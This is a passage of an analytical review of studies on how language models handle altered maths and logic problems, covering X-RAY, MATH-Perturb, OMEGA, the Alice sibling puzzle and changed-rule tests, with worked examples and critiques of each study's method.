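The question as printed has no solution. The formula gives 20 fives and no ones, so there is no way to make 1 cent. At least four ones are necessary, but four ones and 16 fives total only 84 cents. The smallest collection that works has 19 fives and five ones, for a total of 24 stamps. X-RAY is supposed to reject questions without a solution, so either this one was not checked or the checks failed to catch it.

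Changing the number of stamps, the larger value or the highest amount doesn't change the formula. Adding a condition can also leave it unchanged. With 24 stamps, a collection with 19 fives and one with 20 fives both work. If the number of fives must be even, only the collection with 20 fives works.

A third value breaks the formula. Suppose there are 12 stamps worth 1, 5 or 25 cents, the amounts still go up to 100, and the aim is to use as few 25s as possible. Treating 25 as $y$ and ignoring the fives gives four, and would require 24 ones, twice as many stamps as there are. The right answer is three. Four ones are still necessary, and it is best to have no more than that, because swapping any further one for a five raises the total. With $m$ stamps worth 25, there are then $8-m$ fives, and the collection is worth

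$$4 + 5(8-m) + 25m = 44 + 20m$$

Two 25s give a total of 84, and three give 104. With three, the four ones and five fives can make every amount up to 29, which fills the gaps between multiples of 25.

The solver now has to divide the stamps among three values instead of two, and the choice of ones and fives affects how many 25s are necessary. The smaller stamps must still fill the gaps below the next larger value, which is the idea behind the formula. Extending the formula requires understanding why it worked rather than just memorizing it, so adding a third stamp is a reasonable test of whether a model can adapt a method.

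Both models succeeded in a smaller part of the range as Gao and colleagues varied more of the quantities, and GPT-4o's success rate fell more sharply than o4-mini's. The researchers describe the contrast with the digit question as a transition from stable performance under refinement to abrupt failure under restructuring.

### Results on four sets of questions

Gao and colleagues also applied X-RAY on a larger scale. They formalized 5,876 grade-school word problems from GSM8K and took 1,000 samples each from MATH, which contains harder school mathematics, and from public sets of physics and chemistry questions. They tested eight models. For four of them, the table shows the percentage of correct answers on the original questions and the average percentage on the new versions.

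| Model | GSM8K | MATH | Physics | Chemistry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98.35 → 80.00 | 99.72 → 72.58 | 76.38 → 69.85 | 79.60 → 72.29 |
| o4-mini | 98.66 → 80.51 | 98.71 → 69.11 | 79.56 → 69.41 | 80.19 → 75.80 |
| GPT-4o | 97.44 → 66.34 | 85.16 → 57.02 | 76.10 → 43.79 | 81.38 → 43.86 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 98.05 → 71.30 | 85.35 → 60.89 | 88.91 → 45.46 | 89.72 → 49.22 |

On MATH, all eight models lost at least 24 percentage points. GPT-5 lost 27 points, even though it got almost every original problem right. The models differed much more in physics and chemistry, where GPT-5 and o4-mini lost 4 to 10 points, while GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet lost 32 to 43.

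In physics, Claude 3.5 Sonnet beat GPT-5 by 12.5 points on the original questions but trailed it by 24.4 points on the new versions. This may be because Claude had seen more of the public questions in training. A memorization test like the one Fascendini and colleagues ran on riddles would help check this. The table alone cannot show whether the lost points came from unfamiliar questions or harder ones.

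Gao and colleagues examined 100 wrong answers each from o4-mini and GPT-4o. They attributed 34% of o4-mini's errors to arithmetic, 34% to a break in the chain of reasoning and 27% to invented conditions. For GPT-4o, they attributed 51% to broken reasoning and 17% to arithmetic. If restructuring causes failures by making the old method wrong, many of the errors should come from using that method anyway. None of the categories isolates such errors, and about a third of o4-mini's errors were arithmetic mistakes made after it had set the problem up correctly.

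### Training on verified solutions

X-RAY can also produce training material. Because each answer comes from a program, Gao and colleagues can turn the lines of the program into a series of small questions and answers, and a solver can check each step. Their example is a collision between two ice pucks. GPT-5 answered the whole question in one step and calculated half the correct impulse (change in momentum) for the second puck. GPT-4o got the right result when it answered twelve small questions in order. The answers to the first four were stated in the problem.

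The example also shows that the checks can miss a physically impossible collision. The first puck bounces back as fast as it arrived, and the second, which was at rest, moves off at 4.1 metres per second. The equations are consistent and momentum is conserved, but kinetic energy rises from 3.1 to 11.7 joules with no source for the extra energy.

Gao and colleagues trained three open models on step-by-step solutions of this kind and tested them on held-out questions without access to a solver. Accuracy rose in all twelve combinations of model and subject. Ten of the gains were 6 points or less, including one of 0.1. In the other two combinations, GLM-4.1V-9B rose from 43.0% to 77.0% on GSM8K, and Qwen3-14B rose from 28.2% to 58.3% in chemistry.

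They take the gains as a sign that the models had learned to handle structural dependencies, but they did not train a comparison group on similar solutions that no solver had checked. The models may instead have improved through practice on this kind of question or by learning how to present their answers. Either could easily explain two gains of 30 points among ten small ones. The results also do not show whether training helped more with restructuring than with refinement, the comparison most relevant to the claimed asymmetry.

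### Weaknesses in the evidence for the asymmetry

The direct comparison between refinement and restructuring tests two models on two different problems, one asking for a count of numbers with certain digits and the other for the best collection of stamps. Models may find the stamp question harder for reasons unrelated to the operators, such as having seen fewer similar questions. To isolate the operator's effect, Gao and colleagues would have had to refine and restructure the same starting question.

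The account of the stamp example also contradicts the paper's definitions. By Gao and colleagues' definition, restructuring alters the "constraint topology", the pattern of dependence among the constraints. But they write that changing the number of stamps and the highest amount preserves this topology, and the formula above confirms it. Only adding a third stamp value clearly alters the pattern, and they introduce that as a harder version of the question without reporting its results separately. Some of the failures they attribute to restructuring may therefore have occurred on questions with the original structure and larger numbers.

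The large table cannot make up for this, because each average combines all the changes to a set of questions. A 27-point drop on MATH could reflect near-perfect performance under refinement and collapse under restructuring, or an equal drop under both.

Gao and colleagues also use heat maps to plot accuracy against four properties of the solver's work: running time, expression size, reasoning depth and number of possible states. Accuracy was lowest where depth and expression size were both high. But none of these properties corresponds to the refinement or restructuring operators, and the maps do not plot accuracy against the four-part description of structure. The maps are also hard to reconcile with the table. Gao and colleagues describe near-perfect accuracy almost everywhere on the GSM8K maps, yet GPT-4o averaged 66.34% on the new versions of those questions.

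Faulty test items could explain part of the drop. GPT-5's 80% score on variants of grade-school problems is surprisingly low, and o4-mini scored almost the same. If some questions had no solution or a wrong answer key, even a perfect model would lose points on them. The unsolvable stamp question makes this plausible, but the paper gives no estimate of how many faulty items got through. Checking a random sample of the questions GPT-5 got wrong could show how many were faulty.

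### When simple added constraints cause failures

Other experiments provide evidence against the idea that models handle refinement well. The most direct evidence comes from *OPT-Engine* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), which tested DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.1 on standard optimization problems. These included the travelling salesman problem (finding the shortest round trip through a set of cities), the knapsack problem (choosing the most valuable set of items within a weight limit), and planning stock orders at the lowest cost. The models either reasoned in text or wrote code for an external solver.

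Chen and colleagues added simple constraints without changing the size of the problem or adding variables. In the travelling salesman problem, they removed the road between two cities and required the route to include exactly one of two other roads. In the stock problem, they capped the order on one day and set a minimum stock level on another. Accuracy fell for both models, whether or not they used a solver, and the models sometimes left out the new constraints. Accuracy hardly changed when the wording was more complicated or a constant was added to the quantity to be minimized. Each accuracy figure comes from only ten problems, so the exact size of any single drop is uncertain, but accuracy fell across problem types.

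The road and stock constraints are clear cases of refinement. The two roads meet at the same city, so the ordinary rules for a round trip already link them. The new stock rules only narrow the permitted ranges.

The knapsack problem is more complicated. One new rule requires exactly one of the first two items. The other reduces the weight limit by 2 kilograms if item 3 is in the bag. A conditional rule looks like restructuring under X-RAY's definition. But write $w_i$ for the weight of item $i$, $C$ for the limit, and $x_i$ for a variable that is 1 if the item is in the bag and 0 if it is not. Then

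$$\sum_i w_i x_i \le C - 2x_3 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad (w_3+2)x_3 + \sum_{i \ne 3} w_i x_i \le C$$

The rule is equivalent to making item 3 two kilograms heavier, which changes one number and leaves the structure unchanged. This is a problem for X-RAY's definitions in general, because X-RAY calculates width, depth, coupling and dependency length from code that a language model has written. Two correct translations of the same question could give different values, so the same change could count as refinement in one and restructuring in the other.

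Chen and colleagues suggest that models rely on familiar textbook versions of these problems, which have no extra conditions. If so, the important distinction is between familiar and unfamiliar problems, and even a small refinement can make a problem unfamiliar.

Adding a constraint can make a model fail a problem even when its original solution already meets that constraint. *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving* (2026) describes tests in which a model solved a problem correctly and then received it again with such a constraint added. The constraints concerned features such as length, style, keywords or method, and the tasks covered mathematics, code and questions that require combining several facts. Models sometimes failed the second time, either because their reasoning went wrong or because they found the solution but presented it incorrectly.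 Further checks showed that longer prompts and changes in prompt structure did not fully explain the failures. A model that found solutions first and then filtered them would have given the same answer again.

### Many constraints at once

Constraints can also accumulate. In *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, Vasileva (2026) had 15 models write short texts under 1 to 12 rules, such as avoiding a letter, writing an exact number of paragraphs or including particular words. Programs checked every rule, and Vasileva left out combinations that no text could satisfy. She also confirmed that, when given alone, the rules in longer lists were no harder on average than those in shorter lists.

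Each additional rule lowered the average pass rate for individual rules by about 8% of its previous value. With $k$ rules, the rate was close to

$$72.0\% \times 0.922^{\,k-1}$$

With eight rules, models followed each one 40.7% of the time but followed all eight only 5.7% of the time. GPT-5.5 did best, but it followed every rule in fewer than half of its texts once there were seven rules. Twelve of the 15 models fell below half at three rules or fewer. Planning before writing did not help. Letting a model correct its text, or taking the best of five attempts, allowed only one or two more rules before most texts failed.

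Scoring accounts for some of this steep fall. If a model followed each rule 90% of the time regardless of how many there were, and its failures were independent, it would satisfy eight rules together only 43% of the time. But the success rate for individual rules also fell, from about 72% to 41%. Scoring cannot explain that drop, so having more rules must have made each one harder to follow.

The 5.7% is also much higher than it would be if every model had the same independent 40.7% chance of satisfying each rule on every text. All eight rules would then hold less than 0.1% of the time. The complete successes must have come disproportionately from stronger models or easier combinations.

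Most of these rules only exclude texts that would otherwise have been acceptable, so they fit the definition of refinement, but they require more work than the conditions on the digit question. A model can list the candidate numbers and check their digit sums one at a time. It usually has to obey a rule about sentence length or letters throughout the text while keeping track of all the other rules. Vasileva found that rules about the structure of a text lost twice as much of their initial pass rate per added rule as rules about word choice. Simple decisions, such as whether to include a certain word, were least affected. The amount of continuous tracking a condition requires may predict its difficulty better than whether it counts as refinement.

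*PROMPT2BOX* (2026) gives a more general explanation, that each constraint makes the task harder by shrinking the set of valid responses. The digit question shows that this does not always hold. Its prime-sum condition removes 27 of the 28 numbers and makes the answer obvious to anyone who spots the shortcut. Fewer solutions can be harder to find by trial, but the condition that rules out the others may also provide a clue.

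### Problems that require a new method

In *OMEGA*, Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025) provide the best support for the other half of the claim, that models struggle when the solution must take a new form. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. In each experiment, they trained the model on 1,000 mathematics problems and then tested it on new ones. Some were larger versions of the training problems, while others looked similar but needed a different method.

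In one pair of problems, the practice problem asks how many five-letter sequences can be made using up to three Cs, two As and two Ts. The solution goes through the possible numbers of each letter and adds up the arrangements, which gives 130. The test problem asks for the number of sequences of length $n$ when each of three letters is available $n-1$ times. Going through the cases is now impractical, but it is easy to count the sequences that break a limit and subtract them. Without limits there would be $3^n$ sequences, and only the three that use the same letter $n$ times break a limit, so the answer is $3^n - 3$.

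Training often helped with larger problems of the same kind. On logic-grid puzzles, accuracy started at about 30% and rose by 61 points at the difficulty levels used in training and by 53 points at harder levels. In geometry, the gains were 31 and 8 points. Accuracy stayed near zero on most problems that required a new method. One exception was finding the rank of a matrix, where the model did unusually well on the test problems before training and worse afterward. Sun and colleagues suggest that training may have reinforced a habit that did not fit the new problems.

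Sun and colleagues' results resemble the pattern Gao and colleagues describe, but they do not confirm that structure is the cause. Sun and colleagues did not match the two kinds of test for difficulty, and a problem that needs an insight may be harder for anyone. In the counting example, the old method fails because the number of cases grows. The limits on letters work the same way in both problems, and the parts of the problem still depend on one another in the same way. The results are therefore better evidence about switching methods than about restructuring as X-RAY defines it. They also come from a small model after narrow training, which could make it especially likely to repeat the practised method.

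Models can also fail when a problem's structure stays the same. Sun and colleagues gave four larger models, including DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini, increasingly complex versions of problems from the same templates. Accuracy started high and fell towards zero. On a letter-counting problem, dozens of attempts at the highest complexity level produced no correct answers, although a standard method had to track only 36 intermediate results. These models date from early 2025, and newer ones may be able to solve more complex versions.

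### What a fair comparison would require

No one appears to have independently replicated X-RAY's comparison between refinement and restructuring. A convincing replication would use both a refined and a restructured version of each question. For the stamp question, the refined version could require an even number of fives, and the restructured one could introduce 25-cent stamps. With many such sets, researchers could compare the two effects without also comparing different subjects.

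The two versions would have to be equally hard apart from the change in structure. The number of extra words, the size of the numbers and the amount of calculation should be similar. Solver time is a poor measure of human difficulty, since a computer can check thousands of cases where a person would need an insight to avoid checking them. Giving both versions to people would help to compare their difficulty, as it did with the altered riddles.

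The refined and restructured questions also have to be equally familiar to the model. *Can Large Language Models Reason and Optimize Under Constraints?* (2026) cites EHOP, a benchmark on which Duchnowski and colleagues (2025) found that success on hard optimization problems depended heavily on how the problem was presented. If the refined question resembles a textbook exercise and the restructured one does not, the comparison will partly measure exposure to textbooks. Using invented settings for both would reduce that risk. A third version, with an added condition that the original answer already satisfies, would show how much accuracy falls just because the prompt contains another instruction.

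Researchers would need to decide before testing any models which changes count as restructuring, and check that the decision stays the same when the problem is written differently. They would also need to publish accuracy separately for each kind of change. The asymmetry would have strong support if restructuring still caused the larger drop across many questions and several current models, even when the models could use a calculator to avoid arithmetic mistakes. MATH-Perturb, a benchmark of edited mathematics problems, comes closer to this design because it compares small edits that preserve the original method with small edits that make it fail.

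## Small edits that make the familiar method wrong

A hard perturbation is a small edit after which the original solution method no longer works. A simple perturbation changes about as much text but leaves the method usable. If a model handles simple perturbations but fails on hard ones, the change in wording alone cannot explain the failure. *MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) made this comparison with 279 problems from the hardest of the five levels in MATH, a collection of American high school competition problems.

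Twelve PhD students wrote one simple and one hard edit of each problem. They changed as little text as they could and made sure the answer changed. Most simple edits altered numbers that did not affect the method. A hard edit might raise the degree of a polynomial, make a number too large for a case-by-case count, or remove a symmetry that the original solution depended on. The hard versions still looked much like the originals. When Huang and colleagues searched all 279 originals for the text most similar to each hard version, the right original came first at least 97% of the time.

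### Three presenters at a round table

In one original problem, ten people sit at a round table and three are chosen at random to give a presentation. The task is to find the probability that the three sit in consecutive seats. There are 120 ways to choose three people, and ten of these put the three in consecutive seats, one for each person who could be in the middle, so the probability is 10/120, or 1/12.

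In the hard version, the three present in a specific order. The first presenter must sit next to the second, and the second next to the third. Three consecutive seats are no longer enough, because the second presenter has to be the one in the middle. There are now $10 \times 9 \times 8 = 720$ ordered choices. Any of the ten people can be in the middle, and the two neighbours can present in either order, so the probability is

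$$\frac{10 \times 2}{720} = \frac{20}{720} = \frac{1}{36}$$

Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes answered 1/12. It worked out correctly that the three must sit together, but treated that as the whole condition and used the calculation from the original problem. Huang and colleagues ran the problem 20 times, and the model was right ten times. They chose this example to illustrate the mistake, but it accounted for only three of the ten wrong answers, and the other seven had other causes.

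### Accuracy after simple and hard edits

Huang and colleagues tested 18 models, which had to reason in text without tools. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for five of them.

| Model | Original problems | Simple edits | Hard edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.27 | 94.98 | 78.49 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.47 | 91.04 | 78.14 |
| GPT-4o | 67.03 | 62.01 | 39.43 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.52 | 58.42 | 38.71 |
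| Llama-3.1-8B | 36.56 | 31.54 | 10.04 |

All 18 models did worse after hard edits than after simple ones. Simple edits made no real difference to o1-mini, which solved two more problems than before, but after hard edits its error rate was nearly four times as high as on the originals. GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 5 percentage points after simple edits and by almost 28 after hard ones.

The simple edits did expose some plain memorization. MATH has a training set, which developers may use to train models, and a test set. MetaMath-13B, a small model trained on material derived partly from MATH, solved 32.3% of the original problems from the training set but only 7.3% of their simple edits. On problems from the test set, it solved 5.2% of the originals and 7.8% of the simple edits.

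The drops after hard edits do not follow this pattern. GPT-4o lost more on problems from the training set than on those from the test set (31 points against 23), while o1-mini lost slightly less on them (15 against 17). This doesn't rule out memorization, since the test set is also public and models may have trained on it. But a model could also misapply a technique it learned from hundreds of similar problems without having seen the original problem.

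### Harder problems or the wrong method

The main objection to *MATH-Perturb* is that the hard edits also made the problems harder. The annotators were told to make edits that require deeper understanding and harder skills. *Beyond Normalization* (2026), which uses the benchmark to test a method for predicting a model's accuracy, also describes the hard versions as more difficult. The 16-point drop for o1-mini could simply be due to the added difficulty.

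Huang and colleagues focused on hard versions that a model got wrong after solving the original or its simple edit. By inspecting 20 errors, they estimated that memorization caused 40% of such errors for o1-mini and 25% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In these cases, the models assumed that a changed condition still held, applied the old technique without checking whether it fit, or gave what the original question asked for.

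These estimates are very rough. If 20 errors per model is the right reading, they are based on eight and five cases, and the true shares could plausibly be anywhere from 22% to 61% and from 11% to 47%. Even if the figure for o1-mini is accurate, it leaves much of the drop unexplained. The model got 60 hard versions wrong, and eliminating 40% of those errors would recover about 9 of the 16 points. Greater difficulty may well account for the rest.

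It also takes judgement to decide that an error comes from memory. Another original asks for all integers $n$ that satisfy

$$\lfloor n^2/4 \rfloor - \lfloor n/2 \rfloor^2 = 2$$

where the brackets mean rounding down. The only one is 5. The hard version replaces 4 with 9 and 2 with 3, and asks for the smallest such integer, which is 10. In 5 of 20 attempts, o1-mini answered with both 10 and 13. Both numbers satisfy the equation, so the mathematics was right and the model had answered the original request for all values. Huang and colleagues classify this as memorization, but a careless reading of the question would produce the same answer.

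The edit also departs less from the old method than the label suggests. The original solution treats even and odd numbers separately, and the new one can instead split numbers by their remainder after division by 3. For $n = 3k+1$, the left side becomes $\lfloor 2k/3 + 1/9 \rfloor$, which equals 2 when $k$ is 3 or 4. The other two remainders give no solutions. Someone who understood the first solution could extend it to the second problem without a new idea.

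The models rarely recited the original solution outright. They usually produced new reasoning that gradually reverted to the original problem. For 15 of the 18 models, fewer than 10% of the errors on hard versions matched the original's answer, and Huang and colleagues found only one case in which a model gave an identical response to both versions.

*ReverseMath* (2026) documents a cruder kind of error, in which models return the original answer to a problem that now asks for a different quantity. In one case, a model correctly calculated −1, wrote that a number of feet cannot be negative, and then gave 100 − |−1| as 20. The expression equals 99, but 20 was the answer to the original problem. Such errors were more common with older collections such as MATH-500 than with recent ones such as AIME 2025, as would be expected if exposure in training contributed to them. However, reversed problems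 usually include the original answer as a given, so a model could also be copying it from the prompt.

A cleaner design would keep difficulty out of the comparison. *DS-1000* (2022), a set of data science programming problems, separated edits that changed the correct solution from rewrites meant to be harder for human programmers. Codex-002, an early OpenAI coding model, lost 3.4% after edits that left the solution unchanged and 9.0% after edits that changed it. It did much worse on the harder rewrites, so grouping them with the solution-changing edits would have inflated the apparent effect of changing the solution.

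*On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning* (2024) controls difficulty in another way. It uses puzzles in which each person always lies or always tells the truth, and changes all or part of one person's statement so that the answer changes. These are simple perturbations because the method stays the same, and the difficulty also stays roughly the same. It is hard to write an edit that makes the method fail without changing the difficulty at all. Fascendini and colleagues' altered riddles avoid this problem because people found them easier than the originals. The riddles are therefore better evidence that models misapply familiar solutions, while *MATH-Perturb* suggests that models also do this in mathematics that requires substantial work.

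### When the original solution is in the prompt

If models tend to reuse a familiar method, showing them that method should cause some errors. Huang and colleagues tested this by giving models the original problem and its solution before the edited problem. Nearly all the models did better on problems with simple edits, because the solution they were shown needed only new numbers.

After hard edits, the example fixed 24 to 40% of the large commercial models' earlier errors, but it also made them fail problems they had previously solved (18 to 40%). Both effects were weaker in small open models, at 2 to 15% and 4 to 15% respectively. The gains and losses largely cancelled, and most models improved by less than 5 points.

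The round-table problem shows how one example can both help and mislead a model. The original solution includes the fact that there are ten groups of three neighbours, which is also useful in the ordered version. But it counts the groups without regard to order, and a model that copies this step will get the wrong answer, 1/12. A small model may gain and lose little because it makes poor use of the example.

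This matters for systems that look up earlier solutions and add them to the prompt. Because the hard versions are so similar to their originals, an ordinary text search would usually fetch the example that might mislead the model. *MemDev-Bench* (2026) found comparable errors in coding agents with access to records of earlier work on a project. The study examined the agent's failures with five memory systems on 76 tasks that it had solved in all three attempts without memory. In 115 failed attempts, a stored solution had visibly led to the wrong decision. The most common mistake was to apply an old fix to the wrong component or at the wrong stage, sometimes after the agent had already found the right files. Memory could not improve on a perfect record in these tasks, so the count does not show whether memory helps overall.

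### Training on a method that later fails

The OMEGA problems that required a new method tested what Sun and colleagues call "transformative generalization", the ability to drop a familiar method when a problem needs a different one.

For example, one training problem asks for the solutions of

$$-36x^3 + 272x^2 - 412x - 240 = 0$$

The standard approach is to try fractions whose numerator divides 240 and whose denominator divides 36. It finds 3, 5 and −4/9. The test problem is

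$$x^5 + 10x^3 + 20x - 4 = 0$$

which has no solution that is a whole number or a fraction. The trick is to write $x = t - 2/t$. Most of the terms then cancel and leave

$$t^5 - \frac{32}{t^5} = 4$$

This is a quadratic in $t^5$, with solutions 8 and −4. Both give the same real value, $x = \sqrt[5]{8} - \sqrt[5]{4}$, or about 0.196.

Few people would think of that substitution unaided, so failure here could easily be due to difficulty. The experiment on the rank of a matrix (the number of its linearly independent rows) provides better evidence, because training lowered the model's accuracy on the test problems by 30 points, from about 70%, while raising its accuracy on the practised kind by 56 points. The test problems were no harder than before, so difficulty cannot explain the fall. Sun and colleagues suggest that the model applied a habit that didn't fit these problems. If that was not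 the cause, training must have damaged some other ability the model had relied on.

In another experiment, accuracy on the new problems rose by 10 points, but the model was still using the old method, which happened to work on a few easy cases. Sun and colleagues did not run these experiments on larger models, so OMEGA does not show how well those models switch methods.

### Large swings when the method still works

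In a widely discussed puzzle, Alice has some brothers and $M$ sisters, and the question is how many sisters her brother has. The answer is $M+1$, because Alice is also his sister. Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models*, changed the numbers and measured how often models were right.

Every version is solved the same way, but GPT-4 was almost always right when Alice had four brothers and one sister, and almost always wrong when she had four sisters and one brother. Each result came from 60 attempts, and the pattern held under three different sets of instructions. The versions also differed in whether they mentioned brothers or sisters first, which should not matter either. GPT-4 averaged 48% across the four versions, which on its own would have suggested that it was unsure every time.

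Nezhurina and colleagues also asked easier questions about the same family, such as how many girls there are in total, which is again $M+1$. Models that had almost never solved the original puzzle got this right nearly every time, so they could handle the arithmetic and knew that Alice was a girl, but they missed that she is one of her brother's sisters. An earlier version of the paper, *Alice in Wonderland* (Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues, 2024), reports that adding the sentence "Alice is female" raised average accuracy, even though the word "she" had already made this clear. Accuracy still swung between versions of the puzzle.

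These swings are compatible with the small effect of simple edits in *MATH-Perturb*, because Huang and colleagues averaged over 279 different problems. If the edits turned 20 right answers into wrong ones and 20 wrong answers into right ones, the average would not change. Nezhurina and colleagues tested variations of a single puzzle many times, so they could see changes that such an average would hide. However, one puzzle is a narrow test. They acknowledge that their variations are not diverse enough, and some models may have an odd weakness that does not extend far beyond this puzzle.

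Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out in June 2024, a month after the puzzle became public, and solved all four versions almost perfectly. It also succeeded when Bob replaced Alice. But it often failed a new version with both Alice and Bob, which had not been public before the model's release. Nezhurina and colleagues suspect that the original puzzle was in the training data. To show that this could produce the pattern, they trained Llama 3.1 8B on examples of the puzzle. Its accuracy rose from near zero to near 100% on most of the original versions, but it still did poorly on the one with Alice and Bob. The experiment makes their explanation plausible, but a month is not much time for a puzzle to get into a model's training data.

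Reasoning models did better but were still unreliable. Nezhurina and colleagues tested them on a version about male and female friends. DeepSeek-R1 averaged 58.8% and o1-mini 52.9%, and DeepSeek-R1's scores varied widely when the numbers in the puzzle changed. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning scored 0.3%, despite scoring 94.3% on MATH-500. Across this version and two harder ones, o3-mini and o1-preview averaged more than 70% and varied only slightly, but Nezhurina and colleagues could not rule out that these two models had seen similar puzzles in training.

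$M+1$ was correct throughout, so none of these errors can come from the method no longer working. A model may fail after a hard edit for the same reason it fails after a harmless one. An experiment on hard perturbations therefore needs several simple edits of each problem, and several attempts at each edit, to show how much the results vary when the correct method hasn't changed.

### Familiar problems in unfamiliar sentences

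Phrasing can also determine whether a model uses a method it has already learned. Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025), in *Syntactic Blind Spots*, argue that models treat problems with similar sentence structure as similar problems, and so apply the wrong procedure when a simple question is worded unusually. They tested five open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on four sets of arithmetic word problems.

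Each question a model got wrong was paired with a grammatically similar one it had got right. A language model then rewrote the failed question in the style of the successful one without changing its meaning. Accuracy on GSM8K, the set of grade-school problems X-RAY also used, rose by between 4.3 points for Qwen-7B and 11.7 points for Granite-7B.

These gains are probably overestimates. Williamson and colleagues rewrote only the questions that a model had got wrong and added every newly correct answer to its score, so accuracy could not fall. Rewriting the correctly answered questions as well would have shown how often the new phrasing caused errors. Repeating the failed questions unchanged would have shown how many the models could solve on a second try. The rewriting model may also have made some questions easier by removing irrelevant details. Even with these advantages, rewriting corrected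 only 13 to 32% of each model's errors on GSM8K.

Williamson and colleagues also report that the questions the models got wrong had more complex syntax. Their complexity score adds up three parts:

$$\frac{\text{total integration cost}}{\text{number of content words}} + \frac{\text{peak storage cost}}{\text{question length}} + \text{number of content words}$$

Integration cost reflects how many content words separate grammatically linked words, and storage cost is how many grammatical expectations are open at once. The last part of the score is a count of nouns, names, numbers and verbs, although the paper describes the score as independent of length. This count probably makes up most of a typical score, which is between 22 and 29 on GSM8K. Longer questions tend to contain more quantities and require more steps, so the result may only mean that models get longer questions wrong more often.

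*The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (Madhusudan, Chen and Emami, 2026) examined sentence structure more directly. In the title, the cat does the chasing, although a reader might expect the dog to. Models did better on sentences that described something plausible than on those that did not, and this gap widened as the sentences became more complex. People showed no such steady trend. When the structure is hard to follow, the models seem to fall back on what usually happens, which makes this a closer match to the errors on edited problems.

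### Newer models

Newer models have replaced all 18 in the original *MATH-Perturb* experiment, and it is unclear how large the gap is for current models. Huang and colleagues later added DeepSeek-R1, QwQ-32B and Claude 3.7 Sonnet to the leaderboard on their project page, but those also date from early 2025. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, reports that public models now solve more than 95% of competition problems rated up to 5 on its difficulty scale. A current model may therefore solve most of the hard versions from scratch. It may also have seen them, since the benchmark appeared in February 2025.

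*RIDE* (2025) tested 23 models, including GPT-5 and Grok-4, on competition problems that a language model had rewritten to be harder. Commercial models generally lost a smaller share of their accuracy than open ones. These relative drops can be misleading because one of the two tests had only 30 questions. Qwen2.5-Math-72B's accuracy on that test fell by 62.5%, from eight correct answers to three. Because the rewrites were meant to raise difficulty, the results do not show how often a model reused an old method.

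On *GSM-Plus-BN* (2026), a set of edited grade-school problems in Bangla, the best open models scored above 85% when only the numbers changed. Most scored below 80% when the edit added an operation. The added operation requires an extra step, so the lower scores may again reflect greater difficulty. The models may also be weaker in Bangla than in English.

Letting models run code would probably shrink the gap too. Huang and colleagues did not allow code because a short program could solve many of the problems by trying every possibility. In the round-table problem, it could list all 720 ordered choices and count the 20 that fit. Code would help much less with the altered riddles, which caused errors even in models from 2026.

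## Changed, contradictory and undisclosed rules

*MATH-Perturb* changed the problems but not the rules of mathematics. If the rules change, a model has to find out what the new ones are before it can apply them. The new rules may be in the prompt, as the documentation was in the tests with esoteric languages. A rule may also change after training ends, without anyone telling the model. In a game without instructions, the model has to work out the rules from what happens when it acts.

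### Stated rules that contradict familiar ones

Base-9 addition is a simple test of whether a model can follow an unfamiliar rule. There is no digit 9, and a column carries at nine instead of ten. In 27 + 62, the first column is 7 + 2, which makes nine, so the digit is 0 and 1 is carried. The next column is 2 + 6 + 1, which also makes nine, so the answer is 100. In base 10, it is 89. Wu, Qiu and colleagues gave GPT-4 tasks like this in *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023) and found that it did worse than on the ordinary versions. The steps are nearly the same in both bases, so an answer of 89 strongly suggests that the model used the base-10 rule.

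Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, changed a wider range of rules. They used Gemini 2.5 Pro to rewrite problems from MATH. For each one, it identified a rule that the solution relied on, stated an invented rule to replace it, and worked out the new answer. They tested two smaller models, Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B, which they had trained on MATH problems by reinforcement learning. The 7B model solved 74.8% of the ordinary problems but 41.2% of the rewritten ones. The 3B model fell from 64.2% to 36.0%.

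One rewritten problem puts addition and subtraction before multiplication and division, and asks for the value of

$$\frac{3x-2}{x-2}$$

when $x$ is 0. Under the new rule, the numerator is 3 × (0 − 2), or −6, and the denominator is −2, so the answer is 3. The model multiplied first, got −2 for the numerator as well, and answered 1.

In other problems, the new rule is closer to a false statement, because it contradicts a mathematical fact rather than changing a convention such as the order of operations. To find how many divisors a number has, the correct method is to write it as a product of primes, add one to each exponent and multiply the results. One problem changes the last step to addition. Since 12 is $2^2 \times 3^1$, the expected answer is 3 + 2, or 5. The model ignored the instruction and answered 6, which is the true number of divisors (1, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 12).

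Three PhD students checked 50 of the rewritten problems and judged about 93% unambiguous and 95% solvable. Their criteria did not include whether Gemini's answer was right.

Chen and colleagues overstate their case when they call the errors "definitive evidence" that the model recites knowledge instead of reasoning flexibly. They give three examples in which a model used the ordinary rule but do not report how often this happened. Some of the rewritten problems may be harder or have a wrong answer key. The results also do not show that reinforcement learning caused the errors, because the untrained models were not tested with changed rules.

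Another of their experiments is weak evidence that narrow training can lower accuracy on dissimilar problems. They trained the 7B model on 2,000 closely related problems, then tested it on sets of problems that were progressively less similar to the training problems. Its accuracy rose by 7.25 points on the most similar set and fell by 2.5 points on the least similar. Each set had only 80 problems, so the drop was equivalent to two fewer correct answers.

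### Programs with a hidden value

*Executable Counterfactuals* (Vashishtha, Dai and colleagues, 2025) argues that tasks like base-9 addition, which researchers often call "counterfactual", test the simpler skill of reasoning about interventions. In the computer scientist Judea Pearl's terms, this means working out what follows when something is set to a new value. A counterfactual question asks what would have happened on a particular past occasion if one thing had been different. Answering it may require using the known outcome to infer something hidden about that occasion. Base-9 addition has nothing hidden to infer, so it counts as an intervention.

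This shortened version of one of their programs shows the difference:

```python
def f(x):
    r = random.randint(2, 8)
    if x > 15:
        if r < 5:
            return x + r
        return r * x
    return r - x
```

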